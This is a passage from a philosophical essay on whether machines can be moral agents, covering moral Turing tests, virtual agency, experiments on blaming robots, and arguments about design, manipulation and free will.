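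Behdadi and Munthe also suggest that, if we are unsure which entities are moral agents, it is ethically better to include some that are not than to exclude some that are. This caution is easier to defend for moral patients, because an animal may suffer if people wrongly assume that it cannot feel. It is less clear how declining to blame a machine would harm it. Wrongly including a machine can also do harm, if the woman waits for her robot to behave better when she should have complained to the manufacturer.

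### The moral Turing test

Johansson wanted a robot to pass a moral version of the Turing test before anyone held it responsible. *Robots and Moral Agency*, the thesis that includes her essay, treats passing as enough for a robot to count as a moral agent. In the original test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden computer, and the computer does well if the judge cannot tell which is which. In the moral version, which Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000, the judge compares what a human and a machine say about morality, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart.

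When a judge has to tell a machine from a human, the machine might fail the test because it is fairer and more patient than the human. It would be strange to conclude from this that the machine falls short morally. A comparative test has therefore also been proposed, in which the judge decides which responses are more moral. The machine passes if the judge rates it at least as highly as the human.

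It is unclear what passing a moral Turing test would show. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* distinguishes three interpretations of the original test, and each has a moral counterpart. On a behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, which is close to what functionalists say about moral agency. On an inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine imitates, or perhaps duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. This reading suits someone who retains demanding conditions for moral agency and wants to know whether a machine meets them. On a response-dependence reading, a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as a thinking thing. A moral agent would then be anything that judges respond to as a moral agent under the right conditions.

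Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues say in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) that theirs was the first systematic test of either version of the moral Turing test. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, ten short descriptions of people breaking moral rules or social conventions and asked it to explain why each act was or was not wrong. They compared its answers with the best ones from students on an introductory philosophy course, to make the comparison harder for GPT-4. In one case, a man who wants money for drugs follows a stranger into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction. GPT-4's answer mentioned the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy.

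Nearly 300 American adults read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's answers above the students' on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the responder seemed, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked which one. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did significantly better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the test of indistinguishability. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its answers may have given it away, though they allow for other explanations. Its answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324.

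The participants rated the responder's virtue from a paragraph condemning a mugging, which someone without virtue could also write, and they could not ask follow-up questions. They gave their ratings before hearing anything about a computer, and the researchers had expected most of them to assume that a person had written the paragraph. If they did, they thought they were judging a person's character. The ratings are good evidence that GPT-4 could write moral explanations that people admired. They are much weaker evidence that readers would attribute the same virtue to a machine if they knew it had written the explanation, or that GPT-4 had that virtue.

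Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that versions of the moral Turing test measure how well an agent converses rather than whether it performs morally significant actions. The household robot might discuss promises well but never collect the tablets. Giving judges anonymised records of what people and machines had done could meet part of this objection, but the judges would still not know how the machine came to act as it did.

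Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, think a moral Turing test is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system. They recommend verification instead, in which people check how the system applies norms in reaching decisions. To make this possible, designers should make the system transparent by representing that process explicitly. This is good advice for someone building a hospital robot, but it would not settle whether the robot is a moral agent, since a simple program could also apply its norms transparently.

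*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends passing the test as sufficient to show that an artificial intelligence acts morally. A machine might fail because it behaves too well to be mistaken for a human, but failing would prove nothing about whether it acts morally. The Andersons had already distinguished acting morally from being responsible, so a machine could pass without being open to blame.

### Virtual moral agency

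In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh thinks we should ascribe moral agency and responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears to have the capacities we suppose humans to have, rather than try to find out whether it really has them. He points out that people already deal with one another on the basis of appearances, and hardly ever wonder whether a colleague is a zombie. They also treat their dogs and cats as having wills and thoughts of their own. He calls the agency and responsibility that we ascribe on the basis of appearances "virtual".

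Coeckelbergh compares this to the theatre. A good actor appears to have the character's desires and beliefs, and the audience does not ask whether he really has them. The designer's task is therefore to make an artificial actor that performs convincingly. Coeckelbergh thinks his approach also makes sense of computer games, in which players hold characters responsible for what they do although nobody believes the software has a mind.

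He keeps the human ideal of a free, self-conscious and rational agent, adds moral sensitivity and imagination to it, and objects to Floridi and Sanders for lowering the threshold. But he asks only whether an entity appears to live up to that ideal, and prefers to remain agnostic about what is inside it. His view therefore differs from both conclusions already described. He does not say that performance is all there is to moral agency, and he does not treat appearance as a sign of a hidden reality, as one would on an inductive reading of the moral Turing test.

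Virtual responsibility leads only to virtual blame and punishment. A designer could make a robot that looks unhappy when its owner scolds it, and Coeckelbergh thinks the appearance of suffering would be enough for virtual punishment. But he sees little point in punishing robots this way. Although it might satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, he suspects it would make society less humane. When he wrote, he thought that no robot appeared to be a moral agent and that none was likely to soon. Until one did, he thought people should blame robots' users and designers, who do appear to be responsible and would have to show that they were not.

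To support his view, Coeckelbergh says that even courts never get beyond appearances. They cannot know whether a criminal had free will at the moment of the crime, so they reconstruct the scene and the history between the people involved, and some reconstructions are better than others. But courts treat appearances as evidence. If a defendant pretends to be insane and the jury believes him, most people would say the verdict was a mistake, even though he appeared insane. If a prison doctor later caught him boasting about the trick, we would naturally conclude that the jury had been wrong all along.

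Coeckelbergh could answer that the boast is another appearance, and that the jury's reconstruction was inadequate because it left the boast out. This reply is reasonable, but "appearance" then covers everything anyone could find out. For a machine, that would include how its makers built and trained it. A robot's apology may look quite different to someone who knows where the robot got the words.

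### Where the words come from

The woman's helper has a brain and body much like the woman's own. She learned what "sorry" means as a child, when other children hurt her, forgave her and told her to give things back. When the helper apologises, the woman can reasonably suppose that the apology comes from something like what lies behind her own. This background supports the woman's judgement even though she never thinks about it, and premise 2 of the epistemic argument leaves it out.

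Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, describes one difference between people and machines. Human habits, including habits of moral thought, are tied to bodily sensations, which is why breaking them can be painful or disorienting. A computer can revise a pattern in its processing without any such experience, so she expects moral change to work differently in machines than in people. She admits that whether a computer could ever have such experiences is a matter of speculation. Her point gives us less reason to assume that similar behaviour has a similar cause, though it doesn't show that a machine cannot recognise moral reasons.

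Language models raise a further difficulty because the human writing they learn from includes many apologies, excuses, confessions and arguments about right and wrong. A model that had learned only to continue such writing plausibly would often produce a good apology. A good apology is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is a moral agent, just as a good exam paper is weak evidence about whether a pupil knows the subject if the pupil had a copy of the answers beforehand.

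We can put this in terms of probability. The important question is how much likelier the behaviour is if the machine has the relevant capacity than if it lacks it. To update her opinion, the woman multiplies the odds she started with by that ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the behaviour with the capacity ÷ probability of the behaviour without it)

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a robot can recognise when it has wronged somebody. If the robot's apology is ten times more likely with this capacity than without it, hearing the apology raises the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. But if the robot runs on a model that was trained on millions of apologies, the same words may be nearly as likely without the capacity. If they are only 1.2 times more likely with it, the odds become 1.2 to 1, or about 55 per cent, which is barely higher than where she started.

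These figures are invented for illustration, as are those in the table, which shows how her starting point matters too.

| Probability before the apology | Afterwards, if 10 times likelier given the capacity | Afterwards, if 1.2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 53 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 91 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99.2 per cent |

Shared biology and upbringing affect the first column, since they are why the woman might be 99 per cent sure of her helper before the helper speaks. Training on human writing affects the ratio. An insincere helper can also copy other people's apologies, but this hardly changes the woman's view of what her helper is capable of, because she was nearly certain already.

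More conversation with a model adds less evidence than one might expect, because its apologies are not independent. If training explains the first apology, it probably explains the rest. Thirteen independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would together be slightly stronger than a single piece with a ratio of 10, but thirteen apologies from one model cannot be combined this way.

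People also learn moral talk by copying, as a defender of the epistemic argument can point out. Delacroix herself observes that humans, like computers that learn, develop their norms from earlier norms and never start from scratch. Toddlers say sorry because their parents make them, long before they grasp what it means. But parents don't take a prompted "sorry" as a sign that the child understands. They watch whether she gives the toy back when she thinks nobody is looking. We are similarly wary of a defendant whose lawyer has coached him to show remorse. We discount people's words when we know they would probably have said them anyway, so it isn't prejudice against machines to treat a language model the same way.

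A better reply for the defender is that humans and robots must meet the same condition for moral agency, such as an ability to recognise moral reasons, but we need more evidence that a robot meets it. Training on human writing is not evidence that a model lacks this ability. A model might become good at predicting moral arguments partly by acquiring some ability to tell good reasons from bad ones, just as the pupil with the answers may also have studied. Johansson could therefore keep her principle that the same criteria apply to humans and robots, and give up only the idea that the same performance always satisfies them.

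Behaviour that the training does not easily explain would be better evidence. The woman could see whether the robot takes account of a moral consideration in a situation unlike any that people have written about, or whether it keeps a promise that conflicts with another of its goals. Researchers could remove all talk of guilt and apology from a model's training text and see whether the model still produced anything similar. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a comparable precaution for tests of machine consciousness. Researchers can also alter a model's internal workings and check whether its conduct changes as it would if the model were sensitive to reasons.

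Functionalists cannot ignore imitation, although strictly it is a problem only for Johansson, who treats behaviour as evidence of moral agency rather than as what moral agency consists in. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that we could understand rationality and many kinds of moral competence as dispositions, meaning reliable patterns of response to different circumstances. A conversation is only a small sample of such a pattern. If a model gives sensible answers because its training included thousands of similar cases, we learn little from its answers about how it will respond to a case that nobody has described. A functionalist therefore needs the same unfamiliar cases as Johansson to find out what the robot is disposed to do.

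### Blaming people and machines for the same act

If appearance matters as much as Coeckelbergh thinks, it is worth knowing how machines appear to people. Psychologists have studied this by describing the same act to different groups and changing only whether a human or a machine performs it.

In *Sacrifice one for the good of many?* (2015), Bertram Malle and colleagues reported two online experiments with 316 participants. In their version of the trolley problem, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash, killing them all, unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Some participants read that a repairman was at the switch, and others read that it was an advanced repair robot. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the man to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so. They blamed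 the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, although they generally thought he was permitted to divert it.

*People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Malle and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, with 13 studies and 7,670 participants. The studies varied such things as the structure of the dilemma, the prominence of the victim, and whether the participants were Japanese or American. Participants had broadly similar views about what a human and a robot ought to do, which does not support the conclusion that people hold robots to a different, more utilitarian morality. The difference in blame remained only for inaction, with participants blaming the human less than the robot for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

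Malle and colleagues suggest that people appreciate how terrible the decision is for a human and so blame the human less, but do not extend this sympathy to a robot. They describe their evidence for this explanation as mixed. If it is right, the extra blame on the robot does not mean that people regard it as more of a moral agent than the man. They may blame it more because they do not imagine it struggling with the choice, and so do not make the allowance for it that they make for each other.

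*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, found a different pattern in a less dramatic setting. Its two experiments, with 200 people each, used descriptions of bail decisions adapted from real life. They covered eight notions of responsibility, which is useful because "responsible" can mean many things. When humans and AI systems did the same task, participants blamed them, and saw them as causing the outcome, to a similar degree. Participants expected both to justify their decisions, but gave humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present duties and future conduct. People can apparently blame a machine without thinking it has the obligations that normally make blame appropriate.

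*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima et al., 2021) reports two studies, with 3,559 participants in total, on whether the law should treat AI systems and robots as persons. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that did wrong, even though they did not think these agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. And they were unwilling to let the agents own property or have physical independence, without which it is hard to see how a court could fine or imprison one.

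These results make it difficult to treat blame as a sign of moral agency. Many participants seem to have wanted to punish machines without believing that the machines understood what they were doing. They may have been angry about the harm and had nobody else in the story to be angry with, much as people get angry at a car that won't start, or they may have used "punish" to mean something like "switch off". If people blamed machines only when they believed that the machines understood their actions, we could at least ask whether that belief was well founded.

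The findings are also a problem for a simple response-dependence view, on which an entity is a moral agent if people respond to it as one. The same robot would be an agent when people are asked about blame and much less of one when they are asked about duties. A defender could reply that only responses under good conditions count, such as those of people who know how the machine works and have had time to think. This makes the view more plausible, but the defender then has to say what informed people should pay attention to, and the answer will probably be a list of capacities.

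Attributions of agency are better evidence about the people who make them than about the machines. Functionalists who want to preserve our existing practice of ascribing agency need to know what that practice is, and these experiments suggest that it is less unified than philosophers often assume. A hospital that introduces a robot also has good reason to find out whether patients will blame the robot when something goes wrong, since it could then become the kind of excuse that Stahl feared. Manufacturers could encourage such blame by giving the robot a contrite voice and a lowered head. Coeckelbergh wants us to evaluate appearances carefully and not just accept them. One reason to do so is that the companies whose conduct is in question often design those appearances.

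## Conditions demanded of machines and assumed of people

Johansson and Coeckelbergh wanted people to judge machines by the kind of evidence they use to judge one another. Deborah Johnson and Kenneth Himma start from a list of conditions and ask whether a machine meets each one. They assume that ordinary adults already meet the conditions, so they do not ask this about people. That assumption is harmless for a condition like being able to follow a simple rule, but less so when philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anybody meets the condition.

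### Johnson's five conditions

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), took her conditions from action theory, the branch of philosophy that studies the difference between doing something and merely moving. An agent must have internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an intending to act. An outward event must occur, such as the agent moving her body. The internal states must cause that event, the event must have an effect, and the effect must fall on a moral patient, who may be harmed or helped.

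Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the first. If a hospital computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, its internal workings have caused an outward event that harms a patient. But she holds that the computer has no mental states, and that even if we could describe some of its states as mental, none of them would be an intention to act.

To show why intending matters, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something terrible, and both have a gun. Only John forms an intention to act, and he shoots her. Johnson traces this difference to the men's freedom. She admits that the non-deterministic side of human behaviour is somewhat mysterious, but holds that morality and accountability make sense only because of it.

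Johnson seems to accept incompatibilism, the view that nobody could be free or responsible if determinism were true, and to add that people are free. Philosophers call this combination libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine of that name. Behdadi and Munthe point out that it exposes her account of human agents to the standard objections in the free will debate. One objection is that if John and Jack were alike in every respect until John formed his intention, nothing about John explains why he fired, and the shooting looks more like bad luck than a choice. Another is that determinism may be true. Fischer did not want our status as responsible agents to depend on whether physicists discover that it is, but on Johnson's account it does.

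A compatibilist would say that John and Jack must have differed, perhaps in how much weight each gave to Mary's life. On this view, John is responsible because his intention came from his own reasoning, whether or not earlier events determined it. But a compatibilist who says this cannot exclude a machine from moral agency merely because it is deterministic.

Johnson considers the reply that some computers are non-deterministic too. She answers that we have no way of knowing whether they are non-deterministic in the way humans are. This may be true, but it is a reason to be undecided about computers, not to conclude, as she does, that they can never be moral agents. Nobody has shown that human conduct is non-deterministic in the required way either, and she does not hold this against people.

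Johnson's motivation helps to explain the imbalance. She says she wants to use the traditional idea of moral agency to think about computers, not to demonstrate its place in moral philosophy. She worries that people who regard computers as independent agents will lose sight of those who design and use them. She also objects to treating computers as morally neutral. A landmine that kills a child years after a war explodes without anybody's help, but it is there, and explodes as it does, because of what its designers and some soldiers intended. Johnson therefore calls computers "moral entities", meaning components of human moral action. Her aim requires only that designers and users be responsible, and one can hold the makers of a landmine responsible without taking a view about determinism.

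Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, shows how much depends on the first condition. Powers, who worked with Johnson on the account of action that she borrows, still thinks that a moral agent must act on its own reasons, made up of states such as beliefs and desires. But he thinks a computer could in principle have such states. He answers the objection that nobody can find reasons in a computer's hardware or software by saying that nobody can find them in a person's neurons either. A brain scan might help a scientist explain a man's strange behaviour, but it would not reveal his reasons for it. Powers concludes that if we had to inspect a machine's inner states before calling it an agent, we would be setting a standard we could not apply to other people.

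### Himma's definition

Behdadi and Munthe quote Himma's four-part definition of a moral agent from 2009. A moral agent must be an agent, and it must be able to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in clear cases. The last three parts describe capacities, so a person who acts without thinking still qualifies if she could have thought.

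Himma explains free choice as requiring an agent to be the direct cause of its own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man does not freely choose what he does next. But his anger is still the direct cause of what he does, and he seems to be excused because he cannot resist it. Irresistible anger from a brain tumour would excuse him just as much. The example therefore supports a condition about whether an agent can resist its motives, but gives little support to one about where they came from.

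To understand moral rules, an agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as that harming people deliberately without some justification is wrong. It must also notice which facts make a rule relevant. Someone who knows that murder is wrong has not understood the rule if they don't see that setting fire to a man would break it.

The definition does not mention consciousness, but Himma thinks that each part presupposes it. His clearest reason concerns accountability. He argues that praise and censure are rational only as responses to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. If he is right, blaming an unconscious machine would be pointless. Such a machine might still be able to apply a rule correctly, so he needs a separate argument for that part of the definition. Semler and Powers both reject the consciousness condition, though one of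 Powers's reasons is weak. He points out that a book can be about something without being conscious. But a book is about something only because people gave its words a meaning, and Powers himself says that a moral agent needs states whose meaning is its own.

According to Behdadi and Munthe, Himma thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sufficiently sophisticated and similar to an ordinary human being. He does not exclude machines merely because someone made them. His requirement of consciousness is demanding, but in one respect it is fairer than Johnson's condition. Hardly anyone doubts their own consciousness, whereas many people doubt that they have the kind of freedom Johnson describes.

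### The independence argument

A machine might one day meet all of Himma's conditions. Behdadi and Munthe find in Johnson and others an argument that would exclude it anyway, because somebody designed it. They call this the independence argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be the true source of its actions.
2. If other agents designed a thing and programmed it to behave as it does, they are the true source of its behaviour, and it is not.
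3. People design and program every machine.
4. Therefore no machine is a moral agent.

Johnson does not think learning makes a difference. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a kind of harmful software, in each one. The program improves its technique with practice, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She writes that it still "learns as it was programmed to learn".

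The second premise is the most doubtful, because an action can have more than one source. When a woman hires a killer, both are sources of the murder. Johnson describes the designer, the user and the program as acting together. This is a good reason to hold the designer responsible, but it does not show that the program could never be responsible too.

Powers replies that the premise would exclude people. Parents supply a child's DNA, which he compares to software and hardware, and the lessons of her upbringing resemble instructions from outside. She still develops reasons of her own. Powers expects that future computers will also never be independent of their blueprint, but will probably not be entirely determined by it. Behdadi and Munthe observe that a condition that excludes machines because others shaped them cannot distinguish them from human beings, who are supposed to be the clearest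 examples of moral agents.

The comparison is inexact because parents do not normally choose their child's genes, let alone for a purpose. A defender of the argument could therefore restrict the second premise to things that somebody deliberately designed. Floridi and Sanders's description of how people make software is a reply to this narrower premise. Large teams build programs using bought components and automated tools that help to produce much of the code, and the finished program may behave probabilistically or change with use. There may then be no designer whose intentions explain what the program did.

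This is a good reason to doubt that the designers are always the true source, but it does not show that the program is the source. If a bridge falls because forty firms each made a small mistake, no single firm is the source of the whole disaster, but the bridge is not its source in any moral sense either. Floridi and Sanders themselves accept that such complications may lead us to hold an organisation accountable.

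Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, defends the narrower premise by comparing design to covert manipulation. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and uses Y to make it happen. If X only blocks the options that would spare Z, Y may still be responsible for what he does, because he may really have wanted to do it. But if X secretly plants the beliefs and desires that lead Y to hurt Z, Y is not responsible, even though he does what he wants. Courtenage thinks every machine of the present kind is like the second Y, because its designers decide what it will seek and how it will choose. Otherwise they could not be sure it would achieve their goal.

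He does not think randomness would free the machine. A man who rolls a die to choose between two actions has decided to go by the result, but a machine uses random numbers because its designers made it do so. The ability to rewrite its own program would not free the machine either, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design.

That last argument could also be made against people, who, as Wolf pointed out, judge their values by standards they did not create. Courtenage's treatment of companies has a similar weakness. People design companies too, but he thinks a company can be responsible because its members have free will that its design does not control. He assumes, much as Johnson does, that the members have free will, and does not ask whether their beliefs and desires came from elsewhere.

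Courtenage also concedes that a weak enough design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how to do this on its own. He does not say how weak the design would have to be.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

Philosophers of free will have for some time argued about manipulation in much more detail, usually using cases with human victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* credits Derk Pereboom with making the force of the argument especially clear in 2001. His argument uses four cases, which De Marco and Cyr explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024).

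In the first of four cases, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason very selfishly, and so he decides to kill White. In the second, they programmed him in advance to reason this way. In the third, he grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies. In the fourth, he developed them in an ordinary deterministic world where nobody manipulated him. In every case he meets the usual compatibilist conditions, including responsiveness to reasons.

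Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no case differs from the next in a way that matters to responsibility. It follows that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case, and that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom specifies that he means responsibility in the sense of basic desert. In this sense, a wrongdoer deserves blame simply for what he did, whether or not the blame does any good.

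In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana knows the exact state and laws of a deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in 30 years, so she creates a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Many people think that Ernie is not responsible for it. Yet nobody interferes with him after his conception, and he seems no different from any other person in a deterministic world.

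Ernie is a better model than the first Plum for a newly built machine, because Diana finishes her work before he is born. Another of Mele's characters, Sweet Sally, is more like a machine that its makers retrain after years of use. Sally is a very gentle woman until a team of psychologists replaces her values overnight with those of a murderer, Chuck. Chuck enjoyed cruelty when he was young and deliberately made himself wholehearted about it. Sally wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour and does so.

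Compatibilists who take a "hard line" accept that the manipulated person is responsible. Harry Frankfurt took this line in nearly all such cases because he thought it does not matter how an agent came to be in the condition from which he acts. Michael McKenna recommends starting with the fourth Plum. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should be undecided about him. If Pereboom is right that the cases do not differ, she should be undecided about the first Plum as well. A compatibilist who thinks Ernie is responsible should reject the second premise of the independence argument. If a machine has all of Ernie's relevant capacities, a company's plans for it excuse it no more than Diana's plans excuse him.

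Other compatibilists take a soft line, meaning they look for a relevant difference between the victim of manipulation and the rest of us. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* advises against answering Pereboom this way. De Marco and Cyr explain the usual worry that an opponent can respond to any proposed difference by inventing a victim who doesn't differ from us in that way.

Some soft-liners think that the victim is excused because another agent intentionally controlled him. On this view, having a designer could itself excuse a machine, but it would excuse Ernie too. The view also can't explain why Natalie would not be responsible, since she undergoes the same change as Sally because of a strange electromagnetic storm, not because somebody manipulated her. And the view may excuse fewer machines than Courtenage supposes, because Diana made Ernie to bring about one particular event, whereas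 the designers of a delivery cart did not build it to knock an old man over.

Other soft-liners say that Sally is excused because the psychologists bypassed her capacities. They cannot say this about Ernie, who had no capacities to bypass when Diana made him. They therefore have no reason to excuse a machine just because it was designed, though they might excuse one whose makers later overwrote its values.

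Incompatibilists should not rely much on the fact that machines are designed. If Pereboom is right, a deterministic machine does not deserve blame, but neither does its designer if the world is deterministic. A libertarian can say that people make undetermined choices of the right kind and machines do not, but this is a claim about how people and machines work, and knowing that a machine had a designer does not settle it. Engineers could, for example, connect a machine to a physical source of randomness, so that even someone who knew everything about it could not predict its choices.

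Libertarians may reasonably reply that this would not be enough for freedom, and one of De Marco and Cyr's cases supports them. Manipulators treat Paru as the psychologists treated Sally, except that it remains undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills the first neighbour, and many people would still not hold her responsible. But if indeterminism is not enough to make Paru responsible, neither is it enough in John's case when he shoots Mary. Libertarians must then explain what else makes people responsible, and why no machine could have it.

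These conclusions apply only to a machine with the capacities of an ordinary adult, because the people in the examples have those capacities. The examples show that design is a poor reason to exclude such a machine, but they are no evidence that anyone has built one.

### Too strict even for people

John Sullins thinks that some robots can be moral agents without being persons. He argues that traditional ideas of moral agency are too strict even for human beings, and that failing a condition few humans meet should not count against a machine. Some philosophers would make the conditions so strict that only machines could meet them. Behdadi and Munthe mention Nadeau, who claims that only machines can be truly free.

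Sullins also points out that societies once denied moral agency to women and low-caste men and later regretted it. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we exclude, but it does not show that the conditions were too strict. Women could always reason and choose, so the people who excluded them were wrong about them and could have corrected the mistake without changing the conditions.

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, argues instead that the usual case against machine agency relies on "unwarranted metaphysical assumptions even in the case of human agents". This is a fair criticism of Johnson's freedom condition, but it applies less well to Himma's requirement that an agent understand moral rules, since people show every day that they can do this. Tollon replaces the usual account with a functionalist one, but someone who shares his doubts could drop only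 the condition that people can't be shown to meet.

Johnson could defend her assumption by appealing to Kant, whom she cites as the best-known source of her view of moral agency. Kant thought that anyone deciding what to do has to regard herself as free. A nurse deciding whether to wake a doctor can't wait to see what the laws of nature make her do. She has to think of the choice as hers, and she will naturally think of her colleagues in the same way, but she can do her work without thinking of the ward's computer like this. This explains why we assume that people, but not machines, are free. It does not show that people are free, and a nurse who relied on the computer's advice and argued with it as she would with a colleague might begin to assume that it is free too.

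### Training and upbringing

Even if design does not matter in itself, training a machine may differ from raising a child in a way that matters. One difference is that companies usually build machines to serve other people's goals, whereas most parents want their children to have goals of their own. But if a farmer has a son only because he needs a worker, that motive affects what the farmer owes his son more than it affects the son's responsibility for his own actions. If the son grows up and commits fraud, he is as responsible as anyone else.

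Engineers also have more control over a system than parents have over a child. They can test it thousands of times and change whatever they dislike. A child refuses to share, asks why she should, and picks up ideas from friends her parents dislike. She therefore has some part in forming her own character, even if her first acts of resistance came from her genes and surroundings. A machine that can revise its rules from experience may also have some part in forming its character, and Behdadi and Munthe cite the suggestion that such a machine is only "weakly programmed". The difference seems to be one of degree. If parents controlled everything their daughter saw and heard, we might have the same doubts about her as about the machine.

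A parent's control over a child usually fades, but a manufacturer could keep its control over a robot. A mother who dislikes her adult son's values can only argue with him, while the maker of a household robot might be able to replace its values overnight. If Frankfurt was right about the onlooker who stands ready to interfere but never does, the maker's power would not by itself excuse the robot. Using that power might excuse it, because the robot would then be in much the same position as Sally. Two robots with identical values could therefore differ in responsibility if one had developed them over years of experience and the other had received them in an overnight update.

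What the process produces may matter more. A parent tells a child not to pinch her brother because it hurts him, and expects her eventually to see this as a reason. Training a language model adjusts a great many numerical settings until its output scores better on some measure. This might give the model a grasp of moral reasons, or only the ability to sound as though it had one. Behdadi and Munthe think the most promising way to separate people from advanced machines is to require, for independence, a kind of moral competence that people can acquire more easily. They leave open whether anyone can describe such a requirement convincingly. It would still concern what the machine can do, not who made it. *Moral agency, moral responsibility, and artefacts* (2012) sets strict conditions of its own, including a suitable body and a place in a moral culture, but treats the question of whether the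 agent is an artefact as "ultimately a red herring".

Johnson's concern about designers does not depend on the answers to these questions. We stop holding parents responsible for their adult children partly because the parents no longer have much control over what their children do. A company that can still inspect, retrain or withdraw its robot does not have that excuse. Johnson thinks that people who release a program whose behaviour they cannot foresee are putting others at risk, and they would be responsible for that risk even if the program were a moral agent.

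## Whether one set of conditions should cover both

Johnson assumed that people have a kind of freedom that she denied to machines. Floridi and Sanders judged machines by thresholds that may be impossible to specify for people. White, in *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*, wants to avoid such mismatches. He asks for an account of human morality in terms a programmer could use. We could then understand people and machines through "a single comprehensive theory of moral agency", without judging either by a standard taken from the other.

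White's complaint about Moor's typology explains why he wants this. Moor puts normal adults in the highest class, full ethical agents, and expects machines to fall below it, but he never describes people in the terms he uses for machines. White asks how we can then be sure that no humans belong among the explicit ethical agents, or even the implicit ones. A man who applies the rules his parents taught him without ever questioning them might be closer to Moor's disaster-relief robot than to Moor's ideal adult.

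The theory White has in mind is not entirely neutral, however. He thinks the human standard is the only one we have, and that we could hardly call an alien form of agency moral unless it were essentially like ours. A moral machine would therefore have to test its principles against experience and revise them, as people do when they learn from their moral mistakes. White thinks a machine whose designers simply installed its principles would be no more than a very complicated thermostat.

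This condition makes sense given that White wants to build moral machines partly to learn about our own morality. We would learn little about ourselves from a machine that reached good decisions by a completely different route. A hospital that wants an accurate triage program has no such reason, and might prefer a program that can't revise its principles, because the staff could then predict what it would do.

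White is right that a theory of moral agency has to start from human beings, since they are the only examples that nearly everyone accepts. But not every feature of human moral agents has to be a condition of moral agency. Someone who had only ever seen wooden boats could still work out that a boat has to float but doesn't have to be wooden. In her doctoral thesis, Semler warns against assuming that what is enough for moral agency in humans is necessary in general. She also warns against counting something as part of moral agency when it only accompanies it in humans, as moral emotions may.

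Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who lands on Earth, speaks English and gets on with people, though scientists cannot work out what goes on inside it. Some of us would notice TJ's similarities to humans and others the differences, so our intuitions are a poor guide to whether it is a moral agent. Semler proposes that we list the capacities that moral agency requires and ask whether TJ has them, even if its brain turns out to be made of gummy worms. TJ's behaviour would be evidence of those capacities, but unlike Floridi and Sanders, she does not claim that suitable behaviour is all that matters. She insists that it must be possible to test for each capacity, and admits that her method will miss any component of moral agency that nobody could ever test for.

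### Four capacities

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler takes four capacities from demanding accounts of moral agency and argues that a being could have each of them without feeling anything. The capacities are intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these states need not feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich acts on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but the belief doesn't feel like anything, and it may never cross her mind. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling a craving for one. Semler replies to philosophers who link desire to pleasure that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure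 and the desire must be different things.

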